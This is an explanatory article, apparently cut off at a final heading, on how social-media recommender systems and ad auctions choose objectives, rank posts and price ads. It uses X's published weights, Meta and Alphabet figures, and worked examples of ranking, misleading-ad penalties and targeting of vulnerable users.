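# Recommendation and advertising algorithms: commercial objectives, user wellbeing and regulation

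## What the systems do and whose aims they serve

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the posts, videos or products that each user of a service sees. Recommender systems produce Facebook's feed, TikTok's stream of short videos, YouTube's suggestions and Amazon's "you might also like" rows. Related software chooses the advertisements. Whenever a page or feed has room for an ad, this software runs an automatic contest among advertisers, called an ad auction, and shows the winning ad.

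Recommendation systems exist because a large service holds far more material than anyone could look through. The system gathers candidate posts, predicts from past behaviour how the user would react to each, and puts the most promising at the top. It then records what the user does and uses that record to improve later predictions. No editor reviews the result before the user sees it, but people at the company decide what counts as "promising", and most of the argument about these systems is about that decision.

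Engineers call the chosen quantity the objective, and they build the system to make it as large as possible. A navigation app that always picks the quickest route has minutes saved as its objective, so it will send a driver down an ugly road to save one more minute.

Designers often care about something that is hard to measure, so they measure a proxy instead. Schools, for example, use exam marks as a proxy for learning. The two usually rise together, but a pupil who crams the night before can raise their mark and learn very little.

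On social media the usual proxy is engagement, meaning the user actions that the service records, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief financial officer Susan Li described reshares and time spent as "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching". They often are, but people also reshare things because they are furious, and stay because they find it hard to stop.

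Li said on the same call that a large language model now processes every public post in Instagram's feed and in Reels, its short-video product, and labels each for qualities such as topic and tone. The labels help the system predict what a user will do, but better AI does not settle whether predicting those actions is the right objective.

### Users, advertisers, makers and the platform

Users want to be amused, to hear from friends, to find something out or to buy something, and they give mostly time in return. Advertisers want sales, app installs or votes, as cheaply as possible. Creators want an audience and often an income. Alphabet (2026), the parent company of Google and YouTube, states in its second-quarter filing that it pays content providers a flat fee or an amount tied to revenue or subscriber numbers. Creators whose pay depends on revenue have a strong incentive to produce whatever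 the recommender system promotes. The platform wants revenue this quarter and in later years, so it needs users, advertisers and creators to keep using it.

These aims are often compatible. If a runner who needs shoes sees an ad for a decent pair at a fair price, nobody loses. The platform also has a commercial reason to keep users content. In the risk section of its quarterly report for early 2026, Meta warns investors that people who do not find its products useful, reliable and trustworthy may leave or use them less. It lists concerns about wellbeing among the things that could drive users away, along with irritation at the number and quality of ads.

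Platforms have a commercial reason to prevent harms that make people leave. Harms that users tolerate or don't notice, or that keep them on the app longer, don't reduce a platform's revenue in the short run and may even increase it.

The clearest conflict is over how much time users spend and how many ads they see. A user might be content with twenty minutes and three ads, while the platform earns more from forty minutes and eight. Notifications create the same conflict on a small scale. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes an internal Meta presentation from 2020 that contained a graphic with an arrow from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" and another from there to "Less Time Spent". Many users would welcome that result, but a business that sells advertising would lose revenue from it.

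Other parties' interests also conflict. Advertisers want to pay less for ads than the platform wants to charge. An advertiser selling a bad product gains from a sale that the buyer will regret. Creators want their followers to see their posts, but the recommender system may predict that a stranger's video will keep those followers watching longer.

### Why attention is worth money

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, gets almost all its revenue from advertising. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $60.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026, of which $59.4 billion, or 97.6%, came from ads. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to a Deficit* (2026) gives third-quarter ad revenue of $63.06 billion out of $64.60 billion, which is the same share.

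About 3.6 billion people used at least one of Meta's apps on an average day in June 2026. Meta's advertising revenue for the quarter comes to roughly $16.50 for each of them, or 18 cents a day. Any single scroll matters little to the company, but small changes in habit matter when billions of people make them.

Advertising revenue is the number of ads shown multiplied by the average price of an ad, and attention raises both. In that second quarter, Meta showed 14% more ads than a year earlier and charged 12% more for each, so its ad revenue grew by about 27%. When people spend more time on the app, Meta can show them more ads. It told investors that time spent on Instagram had grown by a double-digit percentage in a year, largely because of better recommendations.

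Prices depend in part on how well the ads work, and the company can use records of what people do on the app to make ads more effective. Li said a group of improvements, including models that analyse ads together with users' ordinary activity, had raised ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3% and conversions (purchases and other actions an advertiser wants) by 15.7%. Scrolling therefore gives the company both advertising space to sell and data that helps the ads work. These are the company's own figures, and it had an interest in impressing its audience, but they leave little doubt about how the business works. In its quarterly report, Meta calls the number of its users and their level of engagement "critical to our success" and says a fall in time spent could reduce advertising revenue.

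Alphabet's revenue is more mixed. Advertising brought in $294.7 billion of its $402.8 billion in 2025, according to its annual figures. That was 73%, down from 77% two years earlier. By the second quarter of 2026, advertising's share had fallen to 68%. Advertising revenue grew by 14% over the year, but cloud computing revenue grew much faster.

Most of Google's advertising money comes from search, where a person arrives with a question and the advertiser typically pays when that person clicks. Extra time on the results page would therefore add very little revenue. In *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, Rijo (2026) quotes Alphabet's definition of paid clicks as "engagement by users" and reports that clicks rose 8% and the price per click rose 4% in the third quarter. Together, these increases account for the 12% growth in search revenue reported in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue,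 falling net income* (2026).

YouTube's business model is much closer to Meta's. It took in $11.2 billion from ads in the third quarter, up 9%, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). Alphabet's total advertising share therefore overstates how much the company depends on holding users' attention.

Some platforms also sell subscriptions. TheWrap reports that YouTube has more than 150 million paid music and video subscriptions, and Meta offers Europeans a subscription without ads. An extra hour of use by a subscriber who sees no ads brings in no ad revenue, but the company still wants that person to renew and may well take heavy use as a sign that they will. Subscriptions therefore weaken the incentive to increase engagement without removing it. They remain marginal at Meta, where all non-advertising revenue from its apps, mostly from paid WhatsApp messaging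 and subscriptions, had only just reached $1 billion a quarter by mid-2026.

### What people do, what they say they want, and what is good for them

Defenders of engagement as an objective reasonably argue that people choose freely what to click, and that these choices are better evidence of what they want than anything they tell a researcher. Economists call this idea revealed preference. It works well for groceries but less well for a feed, where each choice takes a second, has no immediate downside, and is made from options somebody else has arranged.

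Suppose a man opens an app at eleven at night and watches an hour of videos about a feud between two strangers. The next morning, he states a preference for fewer feuds and more woodworking. Sleep would probably have been good for him, but he didn't mention it, and no ranking of videos could have provided it. A system that learns only from his behaviour will recommend more videos about feuds.

Stated preferences can also mislead, because people say what sounds creditable or what they wish were true. Someone may ask for serious documentaries, ignore them all, watch comedy, and be better off for it. Asking users is still worthwhile, and the large platforms have begun to do more of it. Instagram and Facebook now let people write instructions for their feeds in ordinary language. As early evidence of the Facebook version's success, Meta reported that over 80% of the people who engaged with it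 had stayed. Retention is a measure of behaviour and doesn't show whether people got the feed they had asked for.

Company research also shows a gap between what people do and what benefits them. An August 2022 Meta presentation, cited by the New Mexico First Judicial District Court, estimated that 7.4% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week did so late at night, at hours "likely displacing sleep for most people". A simple total of time spent does not distinguish this use from daytime use.

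Designing the software to maximise wellbeing instead of engagement is difficult because philosophers have never agreed on what wellbeing consists of. The term means how a person's life goes for that person. Some philosophers think it consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. Others think it consists of getting what one would want on reflection, and others point to goods such as friendship, knowledge and health, which make a life better whether or not the person cares about them. If a woman laughs at videos for two hours and later wishes she had phoned her sister, she had a good evening on the first view but not on the second. On the third, it depends on how much her relationship with her sister matters.

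Researchers measure wellbeing by asking about mood or life satisfaction, screening for depression, or asking people whether they approve of their own use of platforms. These measures can move in different directions for the same person. Results also depend on the comparison, since an evening on Instagram may be worse than dinner with friends but better than a lonely evening. Averages can also obscure differences between people, such as a teenager who found support online and another who found a community that promotes starvation.

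With more serious measures of wellbeing, it is hard to say how much of any change is due to a feed. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court considered rates of persistent sadness, major depressive episodes and suicide among the state's young people, but it also noted evidence from both sides that genes, family, neighbourhood and many other factors shape mental health.

A company that overrides the choices of billions of people for their own good exercises a power that many of them would resent. But ranking by clicks also rests on a judgement that users did not make, which is that clicks are what counts.

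### A mistake in the objective, or a conflict of interest?

AI researchers often cite these systems as an existing case of machines pursuing a badly chosen objective. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, does so in *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell worries that a machine which pursues a fixed objective very competently will sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out, much as King Midas got the golden touch he asked for and then could not eat. Feeds are a natural example because billions of people already use them and their objectives are known in outline. Russell adds that a system built to maximise clicks may do so partly by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. This is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

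The Midas story only partly fits what happens on a platform. Midas went hungry because of his own wish, but much of the harm from a platform's algorithms falls on users rather than on the company that chose what the algorithms should aim for.

If a company wants satisfied customers who will stay for years but tells its system to maximise clicks, the feed may fill with misleading headlines and people may drift away. This is a specification error. The engineers chose the wrong objective, and because the mistake hurts their own employer, they have every reason to fix it once they notice. If the company instead wants revenue and chooses an objective that tracks it closely, it may get the revenue while some users lose sleep they would rather have had. There is no specification error in this case, because the system is doing what the company intended, even though that conflicts with those users'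 interests.

A rough way to tell an error from a conflict of interest is to ask whether the company would change the algorithm's objective if it knew the full effects. If it would, the objective was an error, and user surveys or better predictions may be enough to correct it. These do much less for a conflict of interest, since the company may know exactly what its feed does to people and still decide that a fix would cost too much. Its incentives then have to change, through competition, a different way of charging, or law.

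An outsider who sees only the feed can't tell whose aims it serves, because different aims could produce the same posts in the same order. Internal documents help because they can show what managers knew and what they did next. Even then, the answer may be unclear because a company's short-term and long-term interests can conflict. Meta, for example, tells investors that it sometimes favours longer-term projects over near-term engagement. People inside a company also disagree about its purpose.

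Competition also makes it harder to infer managers' preferences from the objectives they choose. Meta says its rival TikTok has already reduced some users' engagement with Meta's products. Managers who would prefer a calmer feed may fear that, if they alone built one, their users would spend the saved time on another company's app. Their choice of objective then reflects what they think is commercially viable, which may differ from what they would choose if every rival had to make the same change.

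## How a feed is ranked: published code and engineering papers

A large platform's choice of objective ends up as a list of numbers in a configuration file. Most companies keep those numbers secret. X, formerly Twitter, published code for its "For You" feed in March 2023, released a rebuilt version in January 2026 and added the current numbers on 13 August 2026. In early 2026, X was still the only major social network to have published any of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Engineers at Google, Meta and elsewhere describe parts of their systems in papers, and the designs are similar enough for X's code to serve as the main guide.

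### Gathering candidates

When someone opens the app, the system first collects posts that might be worth showing. X (2026) describes two main sources in the notes to its May release. One supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and the other searches posts by everybody else. For that search, the software turns the user's history of likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, and each post into a list of the same length. It multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results. A high total suggests that people with this sort of history tend to react to this sort of post.

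This search is crude, but it takes little enough computing power to run over millions of posts. A slower and more accurate model then ranks the posts it finds. A post that the first search misses cannot appear, however well it would have scored. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's AI-assisted reading of X's August code, puts the number of posts ranked at a few thousand, of which 35 reach the screen. *CAM2* (2023), a paper on Facebook's video service Watch, describes the same two stages, with a few hundred videos reaching the second.

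Before ranking, X's software also removes duplicates, posts that are too old, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts or containing words the user has blocked or muted.

### Predicting each action

For each remaining post, the ranking model estimates how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, open the author's profile and so on. X's May notes list 15 such predictions. Four are for negative reactions: tapping "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. JOPR counted about sixty predictions in the August code, including how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post.

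Twitter's 2023 model used several thousand facts about the user, the author and the post, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). X adapted the model's 2026 successor from Grok, its language model. The new model is a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, and it processes a user's past actions as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. X reports that it has removed every hand-designed feature. Engineers no longer have to decide that an author's popularity should matter, for example, because the model learns what helps predict reactions.

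That makes the system simpler to run but harder to interpret. *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), a comment from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, raises the concern that a model trained on reactions can learn, without any programmer intending it, that anger keeps people on the platform. This is plausible, but the code alone can't show how often it happens.

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a related problem at YouTube. Ranking by clicks tended to promote videos with misleading titles, which viewers soon abandoned, so the engineers trained the model to predict watch time instead. In training, each click was weighted by the minutes watched, and each showing without a click had a weight of one. If YouTube shows a video 1,000 times and 50 people click and watch a total of 200 minutes, the model learns the ratio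 of 200 minutes to the 950 showings without a click, or about 0.21. The true average is 0.20 minutes per showing, and the two figures are close as long as clicks are rare.

Ranking by watch time addresses misleading titles, but people can also watch a video for a long time and regret it. Zhao, Hong, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, describe a later YouTube system that predicts clicks and watch time as signs of engagement, and likes and ratings as signs of satisfaction. The usual reason for such designs, given in *Slate-Aware Ranking for Recommendation* (2023), is that no single action clearly shows whether a user was satisfied. *DSelect-k* (2021) reports the same division between engagement and satisfaction in a service with billions of users, where the model makes eight predictions, including one for "bad clicks".

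In these papers, "satisfaction" means an action the user took on the service. A like is probably better evidence than a click that the user was glad to see a video, but most viewers press neither like nor dislike. Some companies also use predicted answers to survey questions.

### The score formula

The system now has a row of probabilities for each post and needs a single number to sort by. X's formula is a weighted sum:

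S = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ

S is the post's score for one user. P₁ is the predicted probability that this user will take the first kind of action, such as liking the post, P₂ is the probability of the second, and n is the number of kinds of action the model predicts. Each w is a weight, positive for actions the company wants and negative for those it doesn't. A few terms, such as viewing time, use a predicted amount instead of a probability. The model learns the probabilities from data, while people at the company choose the weights. *Enhancing Playback Performance in Video Recommender Systems* (2024) uses the same kind of sum to choose a replacement for a video that would play badly.

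X's weights have changed considerably. The 2023 figures below come from *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, except the two largest, which come from *X just open sourced its algorithm*. The August figures come from *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, Antipov's (2026) article for a Russian security news site. The last column comes from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, which is Mick's reading, as a user, of a release after 24 November. A dash means these sources give no comparable figure.

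| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 | After 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | – |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | – | – |
| Copying the link to share it | – | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | – | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | – | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 | −234 |

Only the ratios between weights affect the order, since doubling every weight would leave each post in the same place. In 2023, X weighted a reply 27 times as heavily as a like. By August 2026 the ratio was 10, although a bonus raises it to 40 for original posts when the author and the reader follow each other.

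The weights in X's August release multiply the chance that a given viewer will report or like a post, not the number of reports or likes it already has. X added a note to the code the next day to clarify this, because many people had divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are, on average, more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they need a much larger weight to have a noticeable effect. If the chance of a like is 5% and the chance of a report is 0.005%, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012.

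The August code also adds to a post's score for the time that the user is predicted to spend viewing it. JOPR found a weight of 0.004 for each predicted second. Taken at face value, thirty seconds add 0.12, as much as a 24% chance of a like. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed the apparent lack of such a term in the 2023 formula, because people can't help pausing at trashy posts that they would never share.

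Other companies combine their predictions differently. For YouTube, Zhao and colleagues raised each prediction to a power that serves as its weight, then multiplied the results. The logarithm of that product is a weighted sum of the predictions' logarithms, so the method is similar to adding weighted predictions, but one very low prediction can sharply reduce the whole score.

Some newer systems build the feed without using a formula to score each item. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at the Chinese video app Kuaishou that generates a list of videos one after another, as a language model generates words. To teach it which lists were good, engineers trained it with a second model that scores lists on predicted watching, liking and following. The new system raised watch time by 1.6% in a live test. Kuaishou therefore sets its priorities during training, where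 an outsider would find them harder to see than in a table of weights.

### Two posts and one weight

Suppose a user's feed has room for one more post. Post A is a friend's photo of a boat she has restored. Post B is a stranger's claim that people who cycle to work are selfish. The model predicts a 30% chance that the user will like A and a 2% chance that they will reply to it. For B, it predicts a 5% chance of a like and a 10% chance of a reply, most likely an angry one. The probabilities and weights in this example are illustrative.

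With a weight of 1 on likes and 2 on replies, A wins:

- A: (1 × 0.30) + (2 × 0.02) = 0.34
- B: (1 × 0.05) + (2 × 0.10) = 0.25

If the company raises the weight on replies to 10, B wins easily:

- A: (1 × 0.30) + (10 × 0.02) = 0.50
- B: (1 × 0.05) + (10 × 0.10) = 1.05

The order flips when the weight on replies exceeds 3.125, where both posts score 0.3625. The user's tastes and the model's predictions stay the same. Facebook made a broadly similar change in 2018.

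Negative weights can reverse the ranking again. Suppose "not interested" has a weight of −80, and the user has a 0.1% chance of tapping it on A and a 1% chance on B. A's score falls by 0.08 to 0.42 and B's falls by 0.80 to 0.25. A ranks first again, but only because some annoyed users tap the button. Users who reply angrily instead raise B's score, because the formula gives the same credit for any predicted reply, friendly or hostile.

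X has started to deal with part of this problem. Mick reports that its software now labels posts that fish for replies and that, according to a description in the code, predicted replies to those posts don't count. He could not confirm that the rule was live, because one switch is missing from the public code. A post like B might not get the label anyway, since it can provoke people without asking for replies.

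### Adjusting, filtering and learning from the response

The weighted sum treats each post separately. X's model can't compare candidates while it scores them, so that a post's score doesn't depend on its neighbours. Ten posts that are each fine alone could therefore make a dull or upsetting feed together, and X partly corrects for this afterwards. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third about 44%, and later ones at least 25%. Another step spreads out similar posts.

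Posts by accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. Post B, at 1.05 before the negative reactions, would drop to 0.79 and still rank above A. X also occasionally lifts a post from a small account to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, which gives it a chance to gather reactions.

A last set of filters then removes deleted posts, spam, gore and other material that X restricts. JOPR reports that the system picks 50 posts and shows 35, so that removals leave no gaps. The rules are stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, because wrongly hiding a post from a followed account is considered a worse mistake. The ad-placement software may then reorder the remaining posts.

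The system records what the user does next and adds it to the history that guides the next search. Engineers also use the records of many users to train the model. The training data therefore depends partly on earlier rankings, because users cannot react in the feed to posts it never showed them. An angry reply to B is also evidence that posts like B get replies.

Companies have to decide how long to wait for a user to respond to a recommendation. *Multi-Objective Ranking for Live-Streaming* (2026) separates quick signs of interest from "delayed" ones, which are chatting, following a channel and spending money. The engineers allow 14 days for the delayed actions.

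### How companies choose the weights

Companies mostly choose the weight for a reply by A/B test, because no theory gives the right one. An A/B test randomly divides users into groups and gives each group a different version. An engineer might raise the weight on replies from 5 to 6 for 1% of users, keep another 1% on the old setting, and compare the groups after two weeks. The usual measures are engagement and retention (the share of people who come back). If the new weight improves these measures and causes no other problems, the company applies it to everyone.

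Covington and colleagues reported that YouTube constantly tuned its final ranking objective using the results of live A/B tests. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, note that X's settings can differ between experiment groups, so two people's feeds may use different weights on the same day. Mick recorded the "not interested" weight as −43.2 in August, then −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and −55.72. The first two changes increased its size by exactly 10% each, and the last by 5%. These round steps look like trial and adjustment, though X has not published the results that prompted them.

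A/B tests are a good way to measure how a change affects the outcomes a company chooses to track. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference between them is very probably due to the change. With millions of users, engineers can detect effects far too small for any user to notice. Harm that makes people leave during the test will also show up in the results.

The simplest reason slower harms can go undetected is that the company doesn't measure them. Suppose a new weight makes 1% of users sleep half an hour less each night. The average loss across the group is only 18 seconds per person, and the company's servers don't record sleep anyway. They do record the extra half hour those users spend on the app, which the company counts as a success.

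*Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (2026) describes tests of YouTube's "Watch Next" list in which engineers measured the effect on all of YouTube, since the list might only be taking viewers from the homepage. This measure excludes what people do outside YouTube, so time they would otherwise have spent reading a book or seeing a friend counts as a gain.

Tests can also be too short. If a feed makes someone lonelier over a year, a two-week test will end before the effect is large enough to detect. Small changes accumulate too, but each test compares the new version only with the previous one. Twenty changes that each raise time spent by 1% raise it by 22% in total.

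The two groups also see posts from the same creators. If only 1% of users get a feed that rewards replies, creators have little reason to write more provocative posts. They have more reason once everyone gets that feed, but by then no group remains on the old setting for comparison.

Companies could catch more of this by leaving a random group of users on an old version for a year and asking them how they are. X's code contains a mechanism for withholding posts in experiments. JOPR reports that it assigns pairs of posts and viewers, and that the default share withheld is zero. The mechanism could measure the effect of showing particular posts, but to learn how a year of the feed affects a person, X would have to assign people, rather than pairs, to different feeds.

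### What the published record leaves out

X now discloses much more about its ranking system than it did in 2025. In the 2025 version, which Bekavac and Mayer audited, all 30 ranking weights defaulted to 0.0 because the real values were stored elsewhere. They found 13 places where the running system depended on something missing from the release, including the instructions Grok used to label posts as spam or low quality. The August 2026 release supplied weights and the code for training the ranking model. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, a vice-president of product at X, said that outsiders could run parts of the system themselves.

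Outsiders can run the published code, but they cannot yet confirm that the published weights are the live ones, or which experiment group a given user is in. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, X's owner, promised in July 2026 to invite outside reviewers to check the live system against the public code. Even an accurate release would quickly go out of date, because the weights change often.

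The training data is a larger gap. X provides artificial data for experiments instead of its users' records, so outsiders can see how the model learns but can't reproduce what it has learned. The paid blue checkmark shows why this matters. Anyone could read in the 2023 code that X multiplied the score of a subscriber's post by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 version no longer applied these boosts. The checkmark was instead an input to the ranking model, where it might raise a post's score, lower it or have no effect.

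Other companies disclose less. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists important predictions, such as how long a user will look at a post, and the signals behind them, but not the weights used to combine the predictions. YouTube's engineers have published the design of their models and the kinds of action the models predict, also without the weights. Meta has said it is working on merging language models with its recommendation systems, which could make a list of signals less informative for the same reason as at X.

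An outsider with full access to the code, weights and data could work out why post B came first. The logs would show that the user replied to it and stayed another ten minutes, but not whether the user enjoyed the argument or was upset by it.

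## How advertisements are chosen and priced

Software predicts how a user will respond to an ad, as it does when ranking posts, but an ad's score in the auction also depends on how much the advertiser is willing to pay. Meta runs this auction billions of times a day, according to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*.

### From the advertiser's goal to the price

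An advertiser starts by choosing a goal, such as views, clicks, app installs or purchases. Meta's *Bidding*, a guide for developers, lists the goal alongside a budget and a bid strategy. The system looks for people likely to take that particular action, so people who click on many ads but buy nothing are valuable to a campaign for clicks but not to one for sales.

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for one such action. Most advertisers no longer set it themselves. Jon Loomer's *How to Win the Meta Ad Auction* explains that, by default, Meta bids whatever will produce the most goal actions within the budget, though advertisers can still control bids manually.

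When an ad slot opens, the system estimates the chance that the user will take the action each advertiser wants. This predicted action rate, which Meta calls the "estimated action rate", is based on the kinds of posts and ads the user has responded to before.

The last ingredient is a quality term. Profitable Media, a marketing agency, lists what feeds it at Meta: how often people hide the ad, whether it looks like clickbait, and what happens after the click. Power Digital, another agency, gives the formula that combines the three:

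V = B × P + Q

The ad with the highest total value, V = B × P + Q, wins, where B is the bid, P the predicted action rate and Q the quality term. Multiplying B by P gives the expected value of showing the ad once, so advertisers with different goals can compete for the same place. For example, a bid of $20 per sale with a 0.1% chance of a sale is worth 2 cents, and so is a bid of $1 per click with a 2% chance of a click. Q acts like an amount of money added to or subtracted from that value.

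Google similarly gives each search ad a score that combines the bid with the expected click rate, the ad's relevance and the quality of the page it leads to, according to its *About Ad Rank*. Google recalculates the score for every search. It also sets a minimum score for entry, and its *Ad Rank thresholds* states that the minimum is higher for low-quality ads and for the best positions on the page.

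The winner usually pays less than its bid. Seonio, a marketing site that summarises Google's rules, explains that an advertiser pays the lowest price that would clear the minimum and beat the next ad. In its example, one shop bids $2 per click with a closely matching ad for running shoes, and another bids $3 with a generic ad. If the score were simply the bid times a quality number, and those numbers were 6 and 3, the first shop would win by 12 to 9. It would pay about $1.50 per click, because a bid of $1.50 would be enough to match the second shop's score of 9.

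In a second-price ad auction, the runner-up's bid largely determines what the winner pays, so an advertiser has little to gain by bidding less than a click is worth to it. Users also benefit, because a relevant ad can beat a richer advertiser's irrelevant one.

### An honest ad and a misleading one

Suppose two companies sell a cream for joint pain, and each bids $20 per sale. One ad promises that the cream eases mild pain in some people. The other promises that it cures arthritis in a week. The system predicts, correctly, that 0.10% of people who see the honest ad will buy and 0.25% of people who see the misleading one will. With the quality term at zero for both, the misleading ad wins:

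- Honest ad: ($20 × 0.0010) + 0 = 2.0 cents
- Misleading ad: ($20 × 0.0025) + 0 = 5.0 cents

To reverse the result, the platform has to deduct more than 3.0 cents, or 60% of the ad's expected value, from the misleading ad. The required penalty rises as the deception becomes more persuasive. If a bolder false claim raised the purchase rate to 0.50%, the ad would be worth 10 cents and the penalty would have to exceed 8.0 cents, or 80% of that value.

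The size of the penalty also affects the platform's income. Suppose the winner pays the smallest amount that would still have won, and there are no other bidders:

| Penalty on the misleading ad | Winner | Platform earns per showing |
|---|---|---|
| None | Misleading | 2.0 cents |
| 1.0 cent | Misleading | 3.0 cents |
| 2.9 cents | Misleading | 4.9 cents |
| 3.1 cents | Honest | 1.9 cents |
| 4.0 cents | Honest | 1.0 cent |

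A weak penalty makes the misleading company pay more while the user sees the same ad. In this example, the platform earns most from a penalty slightly too small to stop the ad from winning. Real auctions have more bidders, which would reduce the income lost when the penalty does stop the ad, and a platform that lets its users be cheated may lose them later. But the platform still has a short-run incentive to keep the penalty weak, and Meta's internal records on scam ads show managers weighing it.

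The platform also has to recognise the deception. People hide ads that annoy them, but someone who believes the arthritis claim has no reason to hide the ad. They buy the cream, and the system records a success. When they find out that it doesn't work, they will probably complain to the seller rather than the platform.

Banning an ad outright works better than any penalty, but only if the platform's checks catch the ad. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026) examined deceptive advertorials, which are ads made to look like news articles, on news websites. The ad networks Taboola and Outbrain served about 64% and 31% of the ads leading to them. A manual check of 100 of these ads confirmed that all were problematic. This shows that many get past the filters, though it doesn't show what share of all the networks' ads are deceptive.

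### Campaigns that run themselves

Advertisers used to choose an audience by age, location and interests, write a few versions of an ad, and adjust their bids. The large platforms now offer to do nearly all of this for them. With Meta's automated tools, called Advantage+, an advertiser can supply a goal, a budget and some product pictures, and the software finds the audience, divides the budget between placements and produces variations of the text and images.

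Two newer systems, Andromeda and GEM, support these tools. Andromeda, which Meta announced in December 2024, narrows a huge number of ads to a shortlist for each user, much as a feed gathers candidate posts. GEM is a very large model that learns from behaviour across Meta's apps and passes what it learns to the smaller models that make the predictions. Meta credited GEM with raising conversions by 5% on Instagram and 3% in Facebook's feed in the second quarter of 2025. The larger gains in ad clicks and conversions that Meta reported a year later came from a broader group of improvements.

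Google's closest equivalent is Performance Max, which uses one goal and one budget to place ads across search, YouTube, Gmail and other Google services. A newer option, AI Max, shows ads on additional searches and adapts the ads' wording. Digital Applied's *Understanding Google Ads Ranking* (2025) gives a 14% rise in conversions as the benchmark for AI Max, though Digital Applied is an agency that sells help with such campaigns.

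Conversion figures can overstate an ad's effect, because the ad doesn't cause every conversion that follows it. A system that is good at finding people about to buy shoes will show them shoe ads and count purchases they would have made anyway as conversions. Advertisers can test for this by running ads in some regions and not in others, then comparing total sales.

Automation also puts the platform on both sides of the sale. Meta sells the ad space and, by default, sets the buyer's bids. It has good reason to get advertisers decent results, since they can spend their money elsewhere, but they can see much less of how it does so.

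Automatically written ads could also make the problem of the two creams worse. If software tries fifty versions of an ad and keeps those that sell best, it may keep an exaggerated one even if nobody at the company or the platform intends to mislead anyone.

### How the system finds vulnerable people

Suppose a lender that charges very high interest bids $40 for each loan application. If 0.05% of most users would apply, showing one of them the ad once is worth 2 cents. If 0.5% of people who are behind on their bills would apply, showing one of them the ad once is worth 20 cents. When competing ads are worth about 5 cents, the loan ad loses almost every auction for most users but wins almost every auction for people who are behind on their bills.

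An ad system can direct a lender's ad to people in financial trouble even if the lender never asked for them and the system has no label for them. It first shows the ad to a mixed group and records who responds. Those people may have watched videos about debt, clicked on other loan ads or used the app at unusual hours. The model then raises its prediction for users with similar records, which makes the ad more likely to win the auctions to reach them. The same process could direct a casino's ads to people who can't stop gambling, or diet ads to people with eating disorders.

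The formula could equally lead a debt charity's ads to the people who most need advice. A high predicted action rate may reflect a need, a taste or a weakness, and the formula does not distinguish between them. How often this causes harm is an empirical question. Auditors have found skewed delivery of job and housing ads even when the advertiser asked for a broad audience, which suggests that the concern is more than theoretical.

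Removing "in debt" from the audiences advertisers can select does little if the model can infer debt from ordinary behaviour. EU limits on targeting face this difficulty, as well as the problem of promotion that never enters the auction, such as a creator's video praising a product for undisclosed payment. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok, counted 1,346 ads of all kinds, of which 751 were undisclosed and 543 were formal ads. The feed's recommender system distributes the undisclosed ads like any other video.

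### Advertising inside AI assistants

People tell an AI assistant things they might not type into a search box, including their budget, their worries and the options they are considering. This makes assistants attractive to advertisers. It also makes a biased answer more harmful, because many users treat the assistant as an adviser.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion at the end of August. That is about $1 a year per weekly user. Meta earns the same amount from a daily user in less than six days. OpenAI could therefore increase its ad revenue a great deal, and may feel pressure to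 do so.

The standard ad in ChatGPT is a labelled card below an answer. In October OpenAI announced a test of picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes a test of "Sponsored Agents", which let people who click an ad talk to an AI agent sponsored by the advertiser.

Google shows ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, but in January 2026 it had no plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). Microsoft has ad formats designed for its Copilot assistant, and Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads elsewhere (*Monetizing Intelligence*, 2026).

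#### How OpenAI separates ads from answers

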